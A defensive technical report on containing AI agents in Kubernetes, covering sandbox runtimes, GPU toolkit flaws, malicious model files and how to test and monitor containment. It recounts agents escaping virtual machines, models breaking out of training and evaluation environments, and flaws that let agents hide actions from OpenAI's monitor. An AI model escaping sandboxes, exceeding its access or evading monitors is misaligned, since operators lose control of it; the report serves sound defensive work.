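gVisor puts a separate kernel, an ordinary program called the Sentry, between an agent's process and the host's kernel. When the process asks to open a file, the Sentry handles the system call with help from a second program, the Gofer, which passes file requests to the host. The process therefore can't call the host's kernel directly, so it can't reach most of that kernel's flaws.

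Google's bulletins on the 2026 flaws support this. Clusters that used GKE Sandbox, Google's version of gVisor, were not affected by CVE-2026-23111 or, according to Google Cloud, by Fragnesia. But the Sentry needs the host's kernel for some operations, so attackers still have a narrower route to it. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers for this reason.

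Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own guest kernel. If an agent exploits a flaw in the guest kernel, it becomes root in a machine that contains only its own pod. To reach the host, it also has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the host and from each other.

Firecracker is Amazon's program for running microVMs. It uses KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, and offers the guest only a few virtual devices, each of which could contain an exploitable bug. A companion program, the jailer, confines Firecracker with ordinary Linux restrictions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defence if someone escapes the microVM. That bulletin reports a flaw in the jailer. In April 2026, AWS disclosed a separate flaw in Firecracker itself, which a root user in the guest could use to crash Firecracker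 or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, lists 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 as the fixed versions.

Neither gVisor nor a microVM protects against flaws in software that runs before the sandbox starts. In 2026 Google reported several flaws in containerd, including one that let an attacker read host files through a container's log. The flaws affected all configurations of Google's service that used its two Linux node images. Google Cloud explains that containerd does part of its work on the host before it starts gVisor.

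### Choosing a runtime in Kubernetes

A RuntimeClass for Kata Containers could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: kata
handler: kata
overhead:
  podFixed:
    memory: 200Mi
    cpu: 250m
scheduling:
  nodeSelector:
    pool: agents
```

A pod selects this class with `runtimeClassName: kata`. The other fields work as follows:

- `handler` names an entry in the configuration of the node's container runtime. If the node has no such entry, the pod fails and Kubernetes doesn't fall back to runc.
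- `overhead` tells Kubernetes how much memory and processor time the virtual machine needs in addition to the pod's own containers, so that it doesn't put too many pods on one node.
- `nodeSelector` sends the pods to nodes where Kata Containers is installed.

An agent that may create pods can get the node's default runtime instead by leaving out `runtimeClassName`, unless an admission policy requires it.

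### What the stronger boundary costs

Each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel and for the program that runs it. The 200 MiB in the example is an invented figure, but at that rate, 50 agents in separate virtual machines would use about 10 GiB before doing any work. Containers in the same pod share this overhead, because Kata runs each pod in a single virtual machine.

An ordinary container also takes time to start. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) measured 568 ms on a cloud server with a solid-state disk, of which creating the Linux namespaces took only 8 to 10 ms. Start-up took 2.69 times as long on a Mac, where Docker Desktop runs containers inside a virtual machine, though the computers also differed. The low-level runtime, runc, took only about 65 ms alone in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

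For agents, loading software may take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) attributes the long start-up times of existing agent sandboxes to loading libraries and datasets. It uses a snapshot that already has them in memory, which reduced start-up time in a test on 15,000 scripts. An operator who finds microVMs too slow should check what the image loads before going back to runc.

Once running, gVisor slows some operations more than others. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company's Kubernetes cluster, reports an extra 2 to 5 ms for each new TCP connection and 20% to 40% more overhead on sequential file reads. The connection delay is trivial next to the 500 to 3,000 ms that a model took to reply. The slower file reads didn't matter there because those agents mostly made calls over the network, but slower reads would noticeably delay a coding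 agent that compiles large projects.

*Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata had the lowest web-server throughput of the runtimes it compared, and runc generally had the highest. The paper studied specialised Arm hardware, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gap. In *Sandlock* (2026), running the database Redis in a plain Docker container also reduced its throughput, to about 76% of normal.

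These figures come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be ranked. Rashidi found the same problem with security tests, because researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

| | runc | gVisor | MicroVM (Kata Containers or Firecracker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | The host's | The Sentry | A guest kernel |
| What an attacker can still target | Every host system call that the filter allows | The Sentry, the Gofer and the host calls they make | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the host code that serves them |
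| Start-up | About 65 ms for runc, 568 ms for a whole Docker start | Also starts the Sentry and Gofer | Also boots a kernel or loads a snapshot |
| Extra memory | Very little | The Sentry and Gofer | A guest kernel and a monitor program |
| Measured slowdown | Redis at 76% of normal throughput under Docker | 2–5 ms per connection, 20–40% on sequential reads | Kata slowest at serving web pages |
| Compatibility | Runs most Linux software | Programs can fail if they need a call the Sentry doesn't support | Runs most Linux software, but the node must support hardware virtualisation |

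The last requirement can be a problem in the cloud, where a node is usually itself a virtual machine and can run others only if the provider allows it. gVisor and microVMs also restrict GPU use.

### Agents that escaped virtual machines

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits asked an agent to escape a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The agent used GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* reports that this model completed 95% of the advanced hacking requests in an OpenAI test, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%.

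The virtual machine ran on QEMU, a widely used program for the purpose, with KVM on a developer's Debian 12 computer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes three rounds:

1. After about an hour, the agent tried an exploit it had written for a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. It crashed the host.
2. The researcher installed Debian's latest kernel. The agent then escaped through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. It combined a published flaw with a bug that the developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. Debian 12 still shipped the old version.
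3. The researcher built QEMU and libslirp from the newest source code, with only the features he needed. Over roughly 12 hours, the agent found several unknown flaws. It escaped with three of them and a kernel bug whose fix hadn't reached Debian.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but only two succeeded, because the first attempt never read the file. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because the researcher expected crashes. This let it examine the software it was attacking, an advantage that a contained agent would lack. The researcher had also switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, though the agent found exploiting those flaws too unreliable.

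On Firecracker, the agent again crashed the host but did not escape. It used kernel flaws that the developers had already fixed in the main source code. The researcher thought the agent might have escaped with more time, but still called Firecracker a substantially harder target. Ordinary hardening also helped on the QEMU machine, where AppArmor stopped an attack through the host's print server and running without a display made one of the new QEMU flaws unusable.

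The restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is not the only one that can do this. After OpenAI removed GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting of an exploit-writing test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. GPT-5.6-Cyber may differ mainly in refusing less.

Firecracker's good result lasted less than two months. In October, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai published PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the host kernel's networking code. A follow-up exploit used the flaw to escape a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that his team spent under $700 on GPT-5.6 Sol, its main reasoning engine. People led this research, so it was not a case of an agent escaping by itself.

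The demonstration ran Firecracker as root without the jailer, which isn't how Amazon intends operators to run it. The jailer would have limited what the attacker could do next. Amazon said its own cloud services were not affected. Other operators had to update the host's kernel and restart. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had fixed packages by the end of October, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing theirs.

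### The case for a hypervisor as the minimum

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that standard container runtimes generally don't provide a strong security boundary on their own. According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC says a hypervisor should be the bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove network access and other privileges the workload doesn't need.

Almost every cloud node already runs on a hypervisor, but it only separates the operator from the provider's other customers, not an agent from the operator's other pods on the same node. For the NCSC's arrangement to contain an agent, the virtual machine must hold only that agent's work. Kata Containers runs each pod in its own virtual machine. An operator without Kubernetes can start a new virtual machine for each task and run Docker inside it.

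The argument for well-configured containers is that they are fast and compatible, and that most flaws can be exploited only under certain conditions. CNCF considers the runc flaws much less risky for operators who use a controlled set of hardened images and check their deployments. Marchand and colleagues note that much open-source agent software uses standard Docker isolation for performance and compatibility, whereas the largest providers typically use microVMs or gVisor. Even raesene advises matching containers to the threat rather than giving them up.

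CNCF's reassurance depends on the operator trusting what runs in the container, and an operator can't vet an agent's commands beforehand. A hardened container is still reasonable when an escape would give the agent little, such as on a disposable test machine with no credentials, no other workloads and no route to an internal network. If the host holds anything valuable, or the model is good at hacking, the agent should have its own virtual machine. gVisor is a sensible compromise on nodes that can't run virtual machines.

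Installing updates quickly matters with every runtime. Trail of Bits now considers a rapidly updated distribution a requirement. It also advises limiting how long agents can run and giving each one a fresh environment.

### Settings that a virtual machine does not correct

Edera, a company that sells virtual-machine isolation for Kubernetes, ran SandboxEscapeBench against its own product, which runs pods in "zones", small virtual machines on the Xen hypervisor. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 of the 18 tasks, mitigated one, and left one, involving a hostPath volume, exposed. The published account includes no independent confirmation of these results, and Edera assessed four of the tasks without running them.

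Edera tested a pod with nearly every dangerous setting switched on. The pod still could not see the host's process list, and its extra capabilities affected only its zone's own kernel. But the testers could read the host's password file and change its scheduled jobs through the hostPath volume. Edera says it "isolates the workload, not the configuration that created it," so the product gave the pod the access its description requested.

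Edera argues that the shared kernel, not misconfiguration, is the root cause of container escapes. Its own result is a counterexample, since the zone had a separate kernel yet the host's files were still accessible. The headline claim of "zero escapes" holds only for deployments without hostPath volumes. Edera recommends rejecting these volumes at admission, the same fix an ordinary container needs.

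In a separate trial that excluded hostPath volumes, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in a privileged zone, the product's documentation and several days to find a way out. The model did not escape. This trial tests the hypervisor better than the benchmark, which uses known weaknesses, but stronger models have since appeared.

Shared folders cause the same problem on a developer's computer. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. The flaw raises a user's privileges in Linux, which the Mac doesn't run, so the agent probably became root in the guest and reached the Mac's files through folders shared with the virtual machine. The researchers' advice to restrict folder access fits this explanation.

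Running a pod in a virtual machine also doesn't change its network access or its identity, so a service-account token works equally well from inside a microVM. Docker Sandboxes and Vercel Sandbox both use microVMs, but the network flaws described earlier could still let data out of them without an escape to the host.

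## What do GPUs and shared AI services add to the risk?

A GPU is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, which suits it to training and running AI models. A coding agent's container rarely needs one, because the agent's model runs on other servers. But an agent that trains or tests models needs a GPU to run its commands, and a company that hosts customers' models has to load the customers' files on its GPU machines. In both cases, untrusted code gets access to hardware and host software that an ordinary container never uses.

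### How a container gets a GPU

On a Kubernetes node with NVIDIA GPUs, the usual steps are:

1. A device plug-in, a program that runs on each GPU node, tells the kubelet how many GPUs the node has.
2. A pod asks for one with the line `nvidia.com/gpu: 1` in its resource limits, and Kubernetes assigns it to a node with a free GPU.
3. The kubelet picks the GPU, and the plug-in replies with instructions for adding it to the container.
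4. While the container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the device files, through which programs talk to the GPU's driver, and the driver's libraries.

Docker has no device plug-in. The operator asks for GPUs when starting the container, and the toolkit does the rest.

The toolkit takes the libraries from the host because they have to match the version of the driver, which is part of the host's kernel. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025), by Ben-Sasson and Riancho of the cloud security company Wiz, shows that the toolkit attaches them as bind mounts.

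The toolkit does some of this work in hooks, small programs that the container runtime calls at set points during start-up. Hooks need the host's privileges to attach files and devices. Before the container runs its first command, a privileged program on the host is therefore processing an image that an attacker may have prepared. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in how the toolkit handled hooks, which let an attacker run code on the host.

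The exposure continues after the container starts, because programs in it send requests to the GPU driver in the host's kernel. Docker's default system-call filter lets these requests through without inspecting their contents, so a bug in the driver gives an attacker one more route into the kernel.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

In September 2024, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw that affected the default configuration of its Container Toolkit. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), a specially made image could give its container access to the host's filesystem. The toolkit checked each file's destination but attached the files later, when the check might no longer be valid. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10, and the Linux distributor SUSE rates it at 8.3 in its *Security update for nvidia-container-toolkit*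 (2025).

CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, was in the hooks and also scored 9.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports Wiz's estimate that it affected 37% of cloud environments. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because an attacker first needs local access and low privileges in a container environment. That lower rating is reasonable for a company that runs only its own software, but less reassuring for an operator whose agents or customers already have this access.

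For these two flaws, controlling the container image matters more than having a shell. Ben-Sasson and Riancho sum up the 2024 flaw as "If you control the container image – you win". An agent is therefore more dangerous if it can write Dockerfiles for images that run on GPU nodes. The runc flaws of November 2025 also make an agent more dangerous if it can write Dockerfiles.

The table lists the fixed versions from The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2024), the UAE Cyber Security Council, AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs the driver, the plug-in and the toolkit on Kubernetes nodes.

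| Flaw | Public since | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed toolkit | Fixed GPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Later than 26.3.1 |

Operators could avoid some of these flaws by using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe a device to the container runtime. The 2024 flaw didn't affect containers that got their GPU through CDI, and neither did CVE-2025-23359, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). CVE-2025-23266 affected CDI only in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) records. Version 1.18.0 made a form of CDI the default, according to ThreatCluster's *SUSE and openSUSE Release Critical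 nvidia-container-toolkit Update*.

The new default did not prevent further vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-24260, which has a severity score of 8.5, is another flaw caused by a gap between checking a resource and using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the vulnerability's publication date as 1 July 2026. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its criteria, so operators have to update.

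Distributors deliver these fixes at very different speeds. Amazon Linux had a fixed package for the 2026 flaw on 20 July, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). SUSE was still releasing updates for the 2024 flaw in November 2025, and Tenable's *SUSE SLES15 / openSUSE 15 Security Update* (2026) lists another from February 2026 for one of the toolkit's libraries. The GPU Operator also installs its own copy of the toolkit, so updating a node's packages may not update the copy that Kubernetes uses. Administrators should check the version that each node's container runtime actually calls.

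### Model files that run code

So far, this report has discussed models that run outside the container and send commands into it. A hosting service puts the model inside the container, along with the program that loads it, and the model's file may contain code.

Many model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, according to the security company Rapid7. Someone who uploads such a model to a hosting service can therefore run commands there without an agent, a prompt injection or a software bug. Rapid7 found files on Hugging Face that looked like ordinary models but installed malware for controlling a computer remotely.

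Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the dangerous ones. When Wiz tested the platform for research published in 2024, Hugging Face's servers would still run a model labeled as dangerous. The label can warn people before they download a file, but it doesn't protect a server that loads the file anyway. Hugging Face says it considered banning pickle files but kept them because so many people use them, often for low-risk tests.

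Hugging Face instead recommends safetensors, a format that stores the model's numbers and a description of their layout, with no code to run. Trail of Bits has audited it. Converting an old pickle file is still risky because the converter usually has to load it first, so the conversion should run in a sandbox without credentials. Some models also come with separate Python files, which certain loading programs run if the operator permits it. Operators should not permit this for models from strangers, whatever format the weights are in.

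### What Wiz reached at three providers

In 2024 Wiz published research on three hosting services, where its researchers had signed up as customers and run their own code. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but Hugging Face and Replicate both published posts confirming the weaknesses Wiz reported.

At Hugging Face, the researchers' model ran in a pod that could get the node's identity from the metadata service. They could use that identity to list the cluster's pods and read secrets. Hugging Face's service for hosting applications isolated the running applications well, but the step that built their images could overwrite every image in a registry shared with other customers. Wiz advised Hugging Face to limit how far the metadata service's replies can travel and to require a login for the registry.

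Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents got a node's credentials from the metadata service through Hugging Face's dataset workers. Those workers belong to a different service from the one Wiz tested, so Hugging Face may have closed this route only in the tested service.

Replicate, which runs models that customers package as containers, had avoided several common mistakes. The researchers' pod was not privileged and had no service-account token. But the pod also contained a trusted container, the director, which passed instructions to the model. Containers in one pod share a network namespace. In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (2024), nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke of Replicate admit that the company had overlooked this.

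The director's traffic to a central request queue was unencrypted, and the model's container had two Linux capabilities, NET_RAW and NET_ADMIN, that let it read and alter that traffic. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the queue held the prompts and results of all the platform's customers. Replicate removed both capabilities from model containers on 2 February 2024 and has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the weakness.

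Replicate's customers still shared one queue. Ben-Sasson and Riancho later used CVE-2024-0132 to get from a Replicate container to its node, where they found the queue's password and reached the queue again. The earlier fixes restricted what a model's container could do on the network, so they did not protect the queue from someone on the node. A separate queue for each customer, or a password limited to one customer's entries, would have reduced the damage in both cases. The researchers also used the flaw at DigitalOcean's GPU service, Paperspace. The node there held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes, and these gave access to customers' secrets.

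SAP AI Core, where companies train and run models on their own business data, had admission rules that rejected containers running as root. But the rules allowed two other settings that let a customer's code bypass the proxy restricting its network access. The proxy ran in the same pod as the code. A network policy that the node enforces from outside the pod is harder to bypass.

Several services behind the proxy required no login. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes six file shares with customers' code and training data, and a server for Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes. The Helm server installed whatever it received, so the researchers could become cluster administrators and read customers' credentials for other clouds. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February 2024. Wiz got around that fix 12 days later, and by 15 May SAP had fixed all the flaws, of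 which SecurityWeek counts five.

### Tools built for trusted users

SAP's open file shares and Helm server are typical of tools that small teams set up on a private network where only colleagues can connect. Leaving them open stops being safe when an agent or a customer's model can connect too.

- Shared model volumes save space, because weights are large and many pods can load the same copy. If the pods can also write there, one customer's code can replace a model file. With a pickle file, the next pod to load the model then runs that customer's code.
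- Caches and queues often use Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Daily Security Review's *AI Tool Uncovers Two-Year-Old Redis RCE CVE-2026-23479* notes that many installations need no password and give every client full rights. This makes other flaws worse. Wiz's *RediShell* describes one, CVE-2025-49844, that let any logged-in user run code on the Redis server. Without a password, anyone who can connect counts as logged in.
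- Notebook servers, which data scientists use to write and run code in a browser, execute what they receive. Without a login, any pod that can contact one can use its files and credentials.
- Job schedulers also run submitted code, often on many machines at once. An open scheduler can give an agent access to every GPU node in the cluster.

Each of these tools needs its own login, with rights limited to one user's or customer's data, and a network policy that admits traffic only from the pods that use it. Models should be stored on a volume that pods mount read-only. As with the package mirror, only a separate job should add files, after it checks their format and digest.

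### Keeping GPUs away from an agent's shell

Most agents don't need a GPU in the container that runs their commands. A ResourceQuota with `requests.nvidia.com/gpu: "0"` makes the API server reject any pod in the namespace that requests one. On GPU nodes, some toolkit configurations also let an image get GPUs by setting an environment variable, and the quota doesn't count those GPUs. The agents' pods should therefore run on nodes without GPUs.

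An agent that needs to train a model can write the training script in its ordinary container. The harness then submits the script as a Job on a GPU node, using an image the operator has fixed, and returns the log and results. The script is still untrusted code, so the Job needs the same restrictions as the agent's pod. Debugging is slower this way because the agent can't try individual commands on the GPU.

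Each customer or level of trust should have its own GPU nodes, although this is expensive if the GPUs are idle much of the time. Operators can instead let several containers take turns on one GPU, but this doesn't isolate the containers' GPU memory. Some NVIDIA GPUs can be divided into partitions with separate memory, but the containers still share the host's driver.

### GPUs under gVisor and virtual machines

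Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend virtual machines or gVisor as a further barrier, and both can work with GPUs, within limits. gVisor's nvproxy component passes GPU requests to the host's driver. It supports only some requests, mainly those for general computation, and only certain driver versions, so an operator may have to wait before installing a new driver. The host's driver still handles every accepted request, so a bug in the driver can endanger the host. If the NVIDIA toolkit prepares the container on the host, a flaw in the toolkit can also take effect before gVisor starts to intercept anything.

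Kata Containers can give a whole GPU to a virtual machine, which is known as passthrough. The driver and the toolkit then run in the guest, so a flaw in either doesn't by itself expose the host. The host's hardware must restrict which memory the card can reach, and the operator has to reset the card before another customer uses it. Firecracker's few virtual devices have traditionally not included a GPU, so it suits containers that run an agent's commands better than those that run models. An operator with only occasional GPU jobs can avoid much of this work by renting a separate cloud machine for each job and deleting it afterwards.

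## How can an operator check that the containment holds?

A cluster can follow all the advice so far and still let an agent out, perhaps because the network plug-in doesn't enforce a policy or someone opened a port for debugging and forgot to close it. An operator can look for such faults by reading the configuration, testing from inside the container, and watching the agent while it runs, though each method misses faults that another can find.

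### Reading the configuration

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit, publishes the best-known checklist, the CIS Kubernetes Benchmark. It covers the API server and other central components, the nodes, and the policies for pods, permissions and networks. Each entry gives the reason for a setting, a way to check it and a way to fix it. One entry recommends turning off anonymous access to the kubelet. The benchmark has separate versions for the large managed services, because customers can't inspect the parts of the cluster that the provider runs.

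The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide*, which the US agencies NSA and CISA first published in 2021, covers three kinds of threat: supply-chain attacks, outside attackers and insiders. An agent that starts with a shell is closest to an insider. The guide recommends scanning images, running containers with few privileges, separating networks, keeping audit logs and reviewing all settings periodically.

Scanners check a cluster against these documents. The open-source program kube-bench runs the CIS checks on a node and reports a pass, a failure or a warning. Many of the warnings concern permissions and policies, which a person has to judge. Kubescape, also open source, checks pods, roles and other objects against the NSA and CISA guide. It can also check description files before anyone sends them to the cluster.

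A scanner quickly finds privileged containers and hostPath volumes. It can confirm that a namespace has a network policy, but not that the network plug-in enforces the policy or that the policy's rules suit an agent. It also can't detect that a permitted server will relay traffic.

Some rules look much stricter than they are. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model suggests ways around lists of forbidden commands and then tries them in a sandbox. ShellSieve tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and could get around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. Someone who only read the lists would probably have approved many of them.

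### Testing from inside the container

To test the containment from inside, the operator starts a pod from the agent's template, on the same nodes, and tries harmless actions that should fail. These include contacting an outside address, the metadata service and the API server, and looking for a file on the host. The operator should repeat the tests after every change, including a plug-in upgrade or a new group of nodes.

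A failed connection doesn't prove that anything blocked it, because the outside server may be down or the container may lack the program that makes the connection. The operator should run the same test from a place where it ought to succeed. Using an outside server that the operator controls also helps, because the operator can check its log to see whether anything arrived.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 such tests, written in Python, for platforms that run code written by language models. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven try harmful operations such as becoming root or filling the disk.

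The tests ran on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in Kubernetes pods with the restricted Pod Security Standard, gVisor, resource limits and a network policy that allows only a few addresses inside the cluster. Eight attempts to communicate with the outside succeeded on a research laptop, but Dyff blocked all of them. The tests also found environment variables with sensitive contents, including keys and IP addresses, which led to a review of whether the container needed them. Admission control would not have caught these variables, because the restricted level has no rule on what environment variables contain.

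The suite's results are limited evidence that a sandbox holds. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues often checked whether an action seemed possible instead of carrying it out. They also counted a test as "denied" if it didn't return the expected outcome, so a test that broke for an unrelated reason could count as a success for the sandbox. An operator has to add tests for the metadata service, the Kubernetes API server and any package mirror that relays requests, because the suite doesn't cover them and all three mattered in the Hugging Face attack.

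A language model can also look for routes that nobody has listed. Rabin and colleagues asked small Code Llama models to write tests, but only about 16% of the raw output was valid code, so the researchers used their own tests instead. Newer models are far more useful. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, says the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated.

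Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run a similar check before they test a pre-release model with reduced cyber safeguards. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access during this trial and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

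If the model finds no way out, that is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. A stronger model may find one, and a model that refuses or gives up early, as GPT-5.2 often did in SandboxEscapeBench, will make the sandbox look safer than it is.

### Watching the agent while it runs

Tests before a run can't show what an agent will do during it. Several kinds of record can, but each has its own blind spots:

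| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Who read a secret, created a pod or changed a role | Commands typed in a shell, and orders sent directly to a kubelet |
| Outgoing connections and DNS queries | Which pod contacted which address or looked up which name | Where a permitted server sends the traffic next |
| System calls | Programs started, files opened and privileges gained | Most activity inside gVisor or a microVM, if the monitor watches only the host's kernel |
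| The agent's transcript | Its commands and its written reasoning | What its programs do in the background, and reasoning it doesn't write down |

In a cluster the operator runs, the API server keeps no audit log until it is given an audit policy, a file that sets how much detail to record for each kind of request. For requests involving secrets, the policy should record only who made the request and when, because a fuller record would copy passwords into the log. To monitor system calls, operators often use Falco, an open-source program that raises an alert when a process breaks a rule. gVisor can send its own record of events to such a program, but the operator has to set this up.

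All these records belong on a server outside the cluster, where an agent that takes over a node can't delete them. The package mirror and the DNS resolver also need logs of their own outgoing traffic, because a request relayed through the mirror looks like an ordinary visit to it in the agent's connection records.

Transcripts are the most direct evidence of what an agent is trying to do, but reviewing them takes a lot of resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated reviewers. OpenAI estimates that this system adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors.

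Reviewing only a sample takes less work but can easily miss rare events. Anthropic says that, before the incidents at Irregular, it generally reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts after the evaluations had run. It later found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 1% of the runs and recognises every break-in. The chance of missing all six is about 0.99⁶, or 94%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 6%. With a 10% sample, the chance of finding at least one is about 47%.

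### Who can stop a run

An agent can keep causing harm until someone notices and stops it. At UK AISI, the alert came three days late, but people acted on it quickly. In OpenAI's DNS incident of September 2026, the delay came after the alert. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours.

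By then OpenAI had a rule for its most serious alerts, which it introduced after the Hugging Face incident, when staff let a run continue despite the alert of 27 June. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, and they may also end the experiment. If the September alert fell under this rule, the response took about five times as long as it should have.

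An operator should name one person on each shift who can stop any run without asking permission. Restarting a stopped run should require a second person. The most serious alerts, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, should stop the run automatically, because an agent works much faster than the person reading the alert.

Deleting the agent's pod is enough if the agent is still inside it. If the agent may have reached the node, a process there can keep running after the pod is deleted. In that case, the operator has to isolate the node with an external firewall, revoke the node's credentials and copy its disk for investigation before deleting anything.

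### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The two companies announced many measures in August 2026, and readers can easily mistake plans for finished changes. OpenAI's technical report lists its measures under "Changes made", although several entries describe tools that the company was still developing.

| Announcement | In force when announced | Unfinished or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August, and OpenAI, 26 August | A requirement for stronger isolation of untrusted code; removal of potentially vulnerable shared services; required monitoring of all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Moving many paused workloads to the new environments; more sensors on hosts; continuous automated attacks on its own defences; a way to halt any type of evaluation across the company; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
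| Anthropic, 31 August | A classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests; outbound traffic blocked by default on its computing clusters | Repairing faulty sandbox settings that its own models had used; reviewing training environments that remained paused; preventing staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection; an independent review with METR |

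Anthropic had started some of these measures before July. In April it made hardening its defences a company-wide priority and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It concedes that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress is harsher, saying that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism is fair, because Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

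Anthropic has also added a new test of the models themselves, after its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour this severe. The test is a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag task that the model can't solve within the rules. It checks whether a model will stay within bounds, but not whether the sandbox would hold if the model didn't.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after setting what it calls new safety and security requirements. The DNS incident happened 23 days later. OpenAI's October post describes offline environments for training and evaluation. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxes as OpenAI's main way of containing models during research. These accounts are more recent than the August plans, but both come from OpenAI, which built the defences.

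### What outsiders have checked

An operator's monitoring system can be misconfigured, as a sandbox can. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

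The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during their visit. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact.

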